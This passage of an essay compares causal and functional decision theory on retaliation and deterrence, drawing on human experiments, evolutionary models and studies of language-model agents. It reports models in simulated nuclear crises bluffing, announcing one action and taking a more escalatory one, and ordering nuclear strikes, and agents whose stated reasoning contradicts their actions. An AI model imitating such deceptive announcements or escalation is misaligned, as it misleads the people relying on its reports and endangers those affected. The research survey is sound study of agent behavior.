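Suppose the defender expected her to share, which would have given him $13. He can now get at most $3, so his frustration is 10. Accepting is worth 3 − 170θ to him and punishing is worth 0, so he punishes if θ exceeds 3/170, or about 0.018. If he expected her to grab, he isn't frustrated, so he accepts however irritable he is. Both patterns are therefore equilibria if θ is high enough. If the payoffs in the running game were amounts of money, a defender who expected respect would retaliate if θ exceeded 4/130, or about 0.031.

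On this account, a threat can work without changing any monetary payoff. If the defender threatens to punish and thinks the challenger believes him, he expects her to share. He will then be angrier if she grabs, which gives her a reason to believe the threat.

Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this with 294 people, who played 20 rounds with changing partners. Punishing cost the defender between $1 and $5, depending on the round. In half the sessions, defenders could send the challenger a free-form message. In a longer version of the game, the challenger had to choose "grab" twice, and the defender could write to her in between.

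| | Challenger shares | Defender punishes after a grab |
|---|---|---|
| No messages allowed | 41% | 30% |
| Messages allowed | 58% | 30% |
| Short game, after a threat | 66% | 43% |
| Short game, no threat | 46% | 18% |
| Longer game, after a threat | 55% | 43% |
| Longer game, no threat | 34% | 23% |

Punishment was clearly more common after threats, but allowing messages didn't change the overall rate of punishment. Defenders chose whether to threaten, so those who already meant to punish may have been more likely to make threats. Punishment was still more common after threats once individual differences were adjusted for, but the same person may threaten only when already inclined to punish.

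The defenders' stated plans are better evidence that messages changed their intentions, because every defender reported a plan, including those whose challengers went on to share. In the short game, defenders planned to punish with an average probability of 38% without messages and 45% with them.

Challengers expected even more punishment than defenders planned. With messages, they put its chance at 60% on average. A challenger who cares only about money should share only if the chance of punishment is at least 53% in the version where punishing is cheapest, and 67% where it is most expensive. Defenders who had made a threat carried it out 43% of the time on average, so threats seem to have deterred more grabbing than they should have.

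### Revenge or functional reasoning?

People may retaliate because they value revenge. If so, they could be following CDT, like a defender with Lewis's implanted desire. *The neural basis of altruistic punishment*, a brain-imaging study, supports this reading. It found activity in the dorsal striatum that appeared to reflect the satisfaction people expected from punishing defectors.

Dufwenberg and colleagues also found that defenders were more likely to punish if they had expected the challenger to share. The anger model predicts this, and it is hard to explain if people care only about money or about how it is divided. But the result is also consistent with functional reasoning, because a defender who thinks his policy of retaliation deters people will expect the challenger to share and will punish her if she grabs.

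Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026), in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, tried to separate several motives for punishing by having 2,010 people in Britain and the United States play six one-shot games. In most of the games, another player could steal 20p from the participant, who could then pay 10p to take 30p from the thief. In one game, a computer decided whether the theft happened. Someone who punishes to deter would spare the other player in that game, while someone who only wants to retaliate might not. In other games, the thief ended up poorer than the participant, so punishing would have made the two less equal.

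The most common strategy was never to punish. The choices of participants who did punish fit a wish for equal payoffs better than an attempt to change anyone's behavior. An FDT defender's choices should look more like deterrence, since it would ignore a theft chosen by a computer. However, the other players were anonymous and had little chance to predict any particular participant, so FDT may not have recommended punishing in these games.

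A better test would keep the wrong and the cost of punishing the same, and vary only whether the challenger's choice depended on the defender's. Before participants heard about the game, researchers could collect enough information about them to predict whether they would retaliate. Each challenger would then read a prediction before deciding whether to defect. In one condition, the prediction would be about the defender she faced. In the other, it would be about a stranger, and the defender would know this.

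| Type of defender | Prediction about this defender | Prediction about a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, cares only about money | acquiesce | acquiesce |
| CDT, values revenge enough | retaliate | retaliate |
| FDT, cares only about money | retaliate | acquiesce |

The defender would choose after the defection, and nobody would learn the choice until the experiment was over. Researchers would also have to ensure that defenders expected equally good treatment in both conditions, because the anger model predicts more punishment from those who expected better. Varying the accuracy of the predictions would provide a further check. With the running game's payoffs, FDT recommends acquiescing below an accuracy of 0.583 and retaliating above it, while a taste for revenge gives no reason to expect a change at that point.

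An FDT agent might still retaliate in both conditions if it thought the stranger reasoned exactly as it did, because a prediction about the stranger would then depend on the decision procedure they share.

### Why a taste for revenge might survive

The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in a 1987 essay, and Robert Frank, in the 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, argued that emotions can serve as commitments. This could explain why people evolved to enjoy revenge even when it loses money. An angry person will retaliate even when she would do better not to. If others can see that she is quick to anger, they will avoid provoking her, so she deters them without having to give up the option of backing down. Topper makes a similar point about trustworthiness. People's faces and mannerisms reveal something of their plans, which is why poker players study their opponents as well as the cards.

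The argument depends on others being able to see a defender's disposition to retaliate. Suppose evolution favors the defenders with the highest payoffs in the running game, and some defenders are vengeful, meaning they always retaliate. If challengers can tell who is vengeful, they respect those defenders and defect against the rest. Vengeful defenders get 0 and the others get −10, so vengefulness spreads.

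If challengers can't tell which defenders are vengeful, they treat everyone alike. When fewer than 5/13 of defenders are vengeful, challengers always defect. Vengeful defenders then get −14 and the others −10, so vengefulness dies out. When more than 5/13 are vengeful, challengers respect everyone, and vengeful defenders do as well as the others as long as nobody defects. But if a few challengers defect by mistake, vengeful defenders do slightly worse. Their share slowly falls below 5/13, and then challengers start defecting against everyone. Economic models of evolving preferences show a similar pattern: preferences that differ from material payoffs can persist when others can observe them, but tend not to otherwise.

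Partial visibility gives a mixed result. Suppose a defender's expression reveals its type correctly 90% of the time. A sensible challenger will also consider how common vengeful defenders are:

- If fewer than about 6% are vengeful, she assumes that an angry-looking defender is probably harmless, and defects against everyone.
- If between 6% and 85% are vengeful, she respects those who look vengeful. Vengeful defenders average −1.4 and the others −9, so vengefulness spreads.
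- If more than 85% are vengeful, she respects even those who look harmless, and the others can benefit from the reputation of the majority.

With occasional mistaken defections, the population would settle near 85%. But the first few vengeful defenders would do worse than everyone else, so something else must explain how vengefulness becomes common enough to matter. The account also assumes that harmless defenders can't learn to look angry.

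Challengers could rely on a defender's past acts instead of its expression. In *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information*, retaliation can survive as a deterrent when others can learn about recent punishment at a cost. The deterrent again works through reputation and doesn't require a taste for revenge.

### FDT in an evolving population

Topper's paper simulates competition between decision theories. In its main simulation, 10,000 agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas against random partners. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7 and mutual defection gives each 4, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, as CDT recommends here, a third always cooperate, and a third follow FDT. Each agent sees a signal of its partner's type that is right 90% of the time. In every generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die,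 with higher earners more likely to reproduce and less likely to die.

With these settings, FDT agents cooperate only with partners who appear to be FDT agents, since both then run the same procedure. In the first generation they average 6.8, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for unconditional cooperators, and they later dominate the population. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and do no better than CDT agents. They start to win at an accuracy of about 65%, though Topper notes that the exact figure depends on the payoffs and other settings. Even when CDT agents begin as a large majority, FDT eventually takes over, but only if the simulation includes a small rate of random mutation.

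Topper's conclusion that FDT can never do worse than CDT in this environment holds only because the simulation ties each agent's signal to its true type. If a few agents in a population of FDT agents always defected but sent the same signals as the rest, they would average 9.4, while the FDT agents would average 6.7 against each other. FDT's success therefore depends on signals that are hard to fake, as the success of anger does.

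The paper's other two games are a transparent version of Newcomb's problem and a contest to guess two-thirds of the average guess. In the Newcomb game, FDT agents took over quickly when the predictor was 99% accurate. With random payoffs and accuracies, they did so in three of six runs, in each of which the predictor was right at least 68.9% of the time. In the guessing contest, the population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents.

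None of the three games includes punishment, so FDT agents never have to accept a loss to hurt someone. The transparent Newcomb problem is the closest to retaliation because an FDT agent gives up $1,000 after the prediction is settled, but by then the agent already has what it wanted, like the hitchhiker who pays.

The predictor in Topper's game also doesn't evolve, whereas challengers in the running game would evolve, and some might come to defect whatever they predicted. Evolution could therefore lead to either of the running game's two Nash equilibria.

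The prisoner's dilemma simulation also has no CDT agents who value revenge, who would be FDT's closest rivals in a game of retaliation. Suppose half of all challengers predict the defender with 90% accuracy, while the other half defect on a coin toss. With the running game's payoffs, a CDT defender with no taste for revenge averages −7. A vengeful CDT defender retaliates against both kinds of challenger and averages −4.2. An FDT defender that can tell them apart retaliates only against the predictors and averages −3.2. If it can't tell them apart, it also averages −4.2, and selection would not favor it over the vengeful CDT defender.

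## What language-model agents do when threatened or wronged

Language models learn from human writing that includes revenge tragedies, textbooks on deterrence and arguments about Newcomb's problem. An agent built on one could therefore retaliate for several reasons. It might work out that punishing now will bring better treatment later, as a CDT agent with a reputation would. It might repeat a habit from its training or play a character that its prompt describes. Or it might follow FDT and punish because the wrongdoer had predicted its decision.

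Researchers have run several experiments in which models could punish, threaten or give way, but none was designed to separate these explanations. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, which OpenAI and Google have since replaced. None of the experiments dates from the second half of 2026, and current models reason much better, so the figures may not hold for them.

### Paying to punish in public goods games

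In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to contribute to its group's project. The researchers multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members. Members of one group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Gürerk and colleagues had run a similar experiment with people in 2006.

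| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments for each reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

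Every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. Llama's agents contributed nearly everything and rarely had anyone to punish, so a low ratio of punishments to rewards doesn't prove that a model is unwilling to punish. o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were each run only once.

Still, a habit of being agreeable, learned in training, seems to explain the models' preference for rewards better than a calculation about how to deter free-riding. A token spent on punishment changes the other agent's payoff three times as much as a token spent on a reward, and a threat of punishment uses no tokens while everyone cooperates, so models making that calculation would probably favor punishment.

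The o1 and o3-mini models, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, contributed less than the other four. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff." This ordinary causal reasoning also discourages punishment. If all seven agents are in the same group, each token that someone else contributes brings the punisher 0.23 tokens, so spending a token on punishment is worthwhile only if it raises later contributions by more than about 4.4 tokens. The researchers also reshuffled the agents' names every round, so no agent could earn a reputation for punishing.

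The same kinds of model can punish a lot in a different setup. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 play together for ten rounds. The multiplier was again 1.6, and a token of punishment again took away 3, but agents couldn't give rewards. Madmoun and Lahlou prompted each agent to maximize its own score and to consider whether punishment was a worthwhile way to enforce cooperation.

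When the agents could exchange non-binding messages, contributions rose from 48% to 71% of their tokens, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Each agent would have ended with 200 if nobody had contributed or punished. Contributions at these rates should have brought each agent about 258 tokens without messages and 285 with them, so punishment must have removed about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them. Each unit of punishment destroys 4 tokens, including what the punisher gives up, so the average agent handed out about 18 units over the ten rounds without messages and 39 with them. Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that agents that signaled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment.

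With a multiplier of 4, messages raised contributions to 100%. Madmoun and Lahlou call the resulting payoff of 480 optimal, but ten rounds of full contributions without punishment would yield 800, and six rounds would yield 480.

The agents also wrote down their reasons. A DeepSeek agent called punishing the lowest contributor a worthwhile investment. A Qwen agent decided to save its tokens and show a willingness to punish later if necessary. A Mixtral agent held back because punishing might start a cycle of retaliation. All three reasons concern the effects of punishing, which is what a CDT agent would consider. The tenth round would be the most revealing, because punishing then can't affect later contributions. An agent that punishes only for future benefit would stop in that round, while a vengeful agent might continue. Madmoun and Lahlou don't report punishment round by round.

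The experiments did show how easily a few sentences can change these agents' behavior. Some groups first played shorter games, and Claude Opus 4.1 then wrote them brief strategic lessons. In one lesson, it wrote that reputation-based strategies had no time to create "meaningful deterrence" in a three-round game. Agents given such lessons averaged 154 tokens in the final game. Agents that had played the same games but received only bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully, averaged 251. If a model had a settled way of making decisions, advice about a different game should matter less than this.

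### Does being punished make a model punish?

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reran the public goods game of Herrmann and colleagues with groups of four agents. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models that newer versions have replaced. The sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Model size | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Correlation between punishment received and punishment dealt next round |
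|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | −0.13 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.12 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.04 |

The option to punish raised people's final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, but slightly lowered those of Qwen agents of every size. Agents that had just been heavily punished were no more likely than others to punish in the next round.

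The experiment gave the models little opportunity to retaliate, so the apparent lack of retaliation in the last column is weak evidence that they wouldn't. The punishers were anonymous, and the prompt that Teo prints for the punishment decision lists only what each member contributed in that round. An agent that doesn't know it has been punished can't retaliate. Teo also notes that the software recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the true amount of punishment may be higher.

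At three of the six model sizes, Teo's agents punished high contributors more than low ones. Herrmann and colleagues had found the same among people in some places, where revenge was a likely motive. Revenge can't explain it here, because the models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters did it in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The largest model punished low contributors instead. The pattern also changed when Teo called the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction," and Teo considers the pattern unsettled.

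Teo also tested whether the agents looked ahead. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it had exactly ten rounds, which is consistent with concern for the future. But when Teo told the model that it was in the final round, it kept contributing about as much as before in all but one of the settings he tried. A CDT agent that cared only about its own tokens would have contributed nothing in that round. Teo concludes that the model recalls a typical level of cooperation for each kind of game instead of working out what to do at each point. Such a model might retaliate in a story about betrayal but give in when playing a game with the same payoffs.

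### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both sides chose from a list of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced, truthfully or not, what it meant to do. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

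Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from putting weapons on alert to using them, and 18% of the time after actual nuclear use or worse. These figures lack a baseline, and opponents might have de-escalated just as often after turns with no nuclear action. No model ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, and a losing side at most fought less hard.

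The models tracked whether their opponents carried out their threats. Claude wrote that one GPT-5.2 opponent's credibility was "shattered" because it had twice bluffed about moving nuclear weapons forward. The few threats that worked came from players who had already shown that they would act. Challengers treat a defender's record the same way in the reputation models of Kreps and Wilson and of Milgrom and Roberts. A challenger should do this under any of the three decision theories, so it isn't evidence of which one the language models follow.

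GPT-5.2's behavior changed sharply when a game had a deadline:

| | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and its opponents learned they could safely pressure it. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening to destroy cities. In one 20-turn game, it was restrained for 18 turns and ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the nineteenth. The simulation sometimes escalated actions by accident, and it turned these strikes into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced.

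Gemini's mistake illustrates a weakness of reputations. GPT-5.2 built its record on turns when it still had time to recover, so that record was a poor guide to what it would do when time was running out. CDT is enough to explain its late attack. Whoever held more territory at the deadline won, so a losing player had little to lose by escalating.

Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and the other would face annihilation. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" to prevent the regime's destruction. The deadline may therefore explain only part of the change.

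Role-play is also hard to rule out. The prompt described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, fond of dramatic gestures and committed to massive retaliation. Gemini, playing that leader, wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait," but it may have been following that description. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. This shows the models differ from one another, but they could all still have been acting the part of Cold War leaders. Several of the stories also included the claim that backing down would encourage challenges elsewhere, so the models didn't have to produce the argument for protecting their reputations themselves.

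A more basic difference from the running game is that escalating in these games normally gained territory, so a player that answered an attack with a stronger one often improved its own position. In the running game, the defender has to decide how to respond when retaliation brings it nothing.

### A game that ends with the first attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler conflict. In each period, two agents running the same model chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes from best to worst without giving numbers: attacking alone, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model.

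| Version of the game | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% |
| Two agents, exactly ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents, unknown length, with public messages | 42.5% |

When the agents didn't know how many periods there would be, most wars began in the first. When they knew there would be exactly ten, they attacked after 1.7 peaceful periods on average, and many explained their choice by backward induction. Teo's Qwen agents had ignored even an explicit final round, so models evidently differ in how far they look ahead.

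In this game, an agent that does nothing and is attacked can't respond, so neither side can threaten to retaliate. Without that threat, non-binding messages reduced the number of wars by about a third, but more than two games in five still ended in an attack. Researchers could easily add a final move that lets the victim harm the attacker at some loss to itself, then test whether models retaliate and whether the prospect of retaliation prevents attacks.

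### Redirecting threats to a harmless target

The experiments so far put models in conflict with each other. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) studies how a model responds to threats against the person it represents. A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that others will threaten something harmless. It is one way to get the kind of safe Pareto improvement that could make failed threats less destructive.

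In one of the 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner named David buy a listing in its directory. It threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors if he refuses. David could tell his AI agent to care as much about preventing the company from burning that amount of its own money as about preventing the rumors. Threatening to burn the money would then be as likely to get the company its fee as threatening to spread rumors. If the agent refused and the company burned the money, David would lose nothing.

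The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models, all of them now several generations old, and compared three main ways of giving a model this goal:

- **Instructions:** They explained the surrogate goal in the prompt.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three steps:** The model first checked whether a message contained a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrote the message as the corresponding real threat, and then responded to that in a fresh conversation.

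The goal was for a model to give in to a threat to burn money exactly as often as it gives in to the real threat. Fine-tuning came closest, the three-step method was a close second, and instructions alone did much worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's choices by about 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. However, GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so with that model the three-step method produced usable responses in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

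Surrogate goals involve the same conflict between policy and act as retaliation does. Once the company has threatened to burn its own money, David loses the fee if his agent gives in and nothing if it refuses. A CDT agent that cared only about David would therefore refuse, and a company that foresaw this would go back to threatening to spread rumors. The surrogate goal protects David only if his agent sometimes pays to prevent something harmless, just as the defender's threat to retaliate protects the defender only if it would accept a further loss.

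The three-step method gets around this by showing the model only the real threat in the last step, so the model doesn't know that refusing would be harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues chose separate conversations partly because a model that knew this might be less willing to give in. The surrounding software therefore acts as a commitment device. An FDT agent might keep to the policy without the software if the company could predict the agent's response, though FDT would often recommend refusing both threats.

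A surrogate goal could also give an agent's owner less reason to make sure that the agent respects others. Suppose the challenger's agent has a surrogate goal that makes it as averse to the defender burning 4 units as it is to ordinary retaliation. The threat to burn 4 units would then deter the agent just as well, but if the agent defected anyway, its owner would keep the 5 units from the defection instead of ending up with −8.

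The main results don't show how these models respond to threats by default, because the researchers first rewrote the prompt to get more varied and sensible behavior. In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. One pointless threat was to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. Both behaviors look more like habits than calculations, although refusing every threat resembles what FDT recommends against a good predictor. Paying to prevent someone from baking pizzas makes no sense under any of the three theories.

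The study also had no live threatener and measured only how the target responded, so we don't know whether a real threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

### Copies that don't know they are copies

FDT differs most clearly from CDT when an agent's choice is linked to someone else's. Several of these experiments happened to create such links by having copies of one model play each other. In Chupilkin's game, two copies received nearly identical prompts. If each knew this, FDT would favor restraint, because the copies would tend to choose alike and mutual restraint is better than mutual attack. Yet every game with a known end led to war. In the public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of o1-mini would each have earned 32 tokens a round if all contributed everything, but only 20 if all contributed nothing.

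These results would be strong evidence against FDT if the agents had known they were playing copies of themselves. But Chupilkin's prompt described the other player only as another agent, and the public goods prompt called the others participants. An FDT agent that thought it was playing strangers might also have attacked or contributed nothing.

Copies of a model don't always act alike. About half the wars in Chupilkin's basic game began with only one copy attacking, even though both faced the same situation. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a challenger who consults one copy of the defender can't predict the defender perfectly.

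Telling models that they are similar may make them cooperate. For example, programs written by DeepSeek-V3 cooperated on most moves with programs whose code looked like their own. But this wouldn't show that similarity also makes models retaliate. A defender and a challenger face different choices, unlike two copies in a prisoner's dilemma, so similarity matters to the defender only if the challenger uses it to predict him, perhaps by asking what she would do in his place. None of these experiments tested a defender who was told that the challenger had used similarity to predict him and who could then retaliate at a loss to himself.

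### What models say and what they do

The decision theory a model says it follows might not predict its behavior. A model has probably been trained on many discussions of Newcomb's problem and can repeat the case for taking one box. It might still acquiesce after a defection, where it has no familiar argument to follow. Another model might defend taking both boxes but retaliate when wronged, because wronged characters in stories usually do.

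In several cases in Payne's simulations, a model's actions did not match its reasoning. GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness of the situation was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms," and kept losing in the same way. Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risk of escalation, but escalated to threatening cities on the same turn. Once a crisis became serious, Claude also often went further than it had announced, doing so 70% of the time when it took an action in the middle of the nuclear range.

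A better test would look at what models do when the theories give different advice. The previous section described an experiment in which a challenger reads a prediction about either the defender or a stranger. This is much easier to run with models, because researchers can get the prediction by running the defender's own model. Suppose the model retaliates after a defection with probability *r*. The challenger asks one copy what it would do, respects the defender if the copy retaliates, and otherwise defects. With the running game's payoffs, the defender's average is:

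−(1 − *r*)(10 + 4*r*)

This is −10 if the model never retaliates, −6 if it retaliates half the time, and 0 if it always does. FDT therefore recommends always retaliating. CDT recommends acquiescing after a defection, because the copy has already answered. In a second condition, the challenger would consult an unrelated model, and FDT would also recommend acquiescing. A model that retaliates out of habit would probably do so in both conditions.

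The researchers would have to make clear to the defender that it isn't the copy. Otherwise even a CDT model might retaliate, as it might when it can't tell a trial from a real encounter. They could ask the copy a hypothetical question and tell the defender that its own decision is real, but they would need to check that answers to the hypothetical question still predict real decisions.

They could also present the same payoffs as a dispute between shops, a border conflict and a plain table of numbers. A model that retaliates in the border conflict but gives in when shown the table is probably responding to the story.
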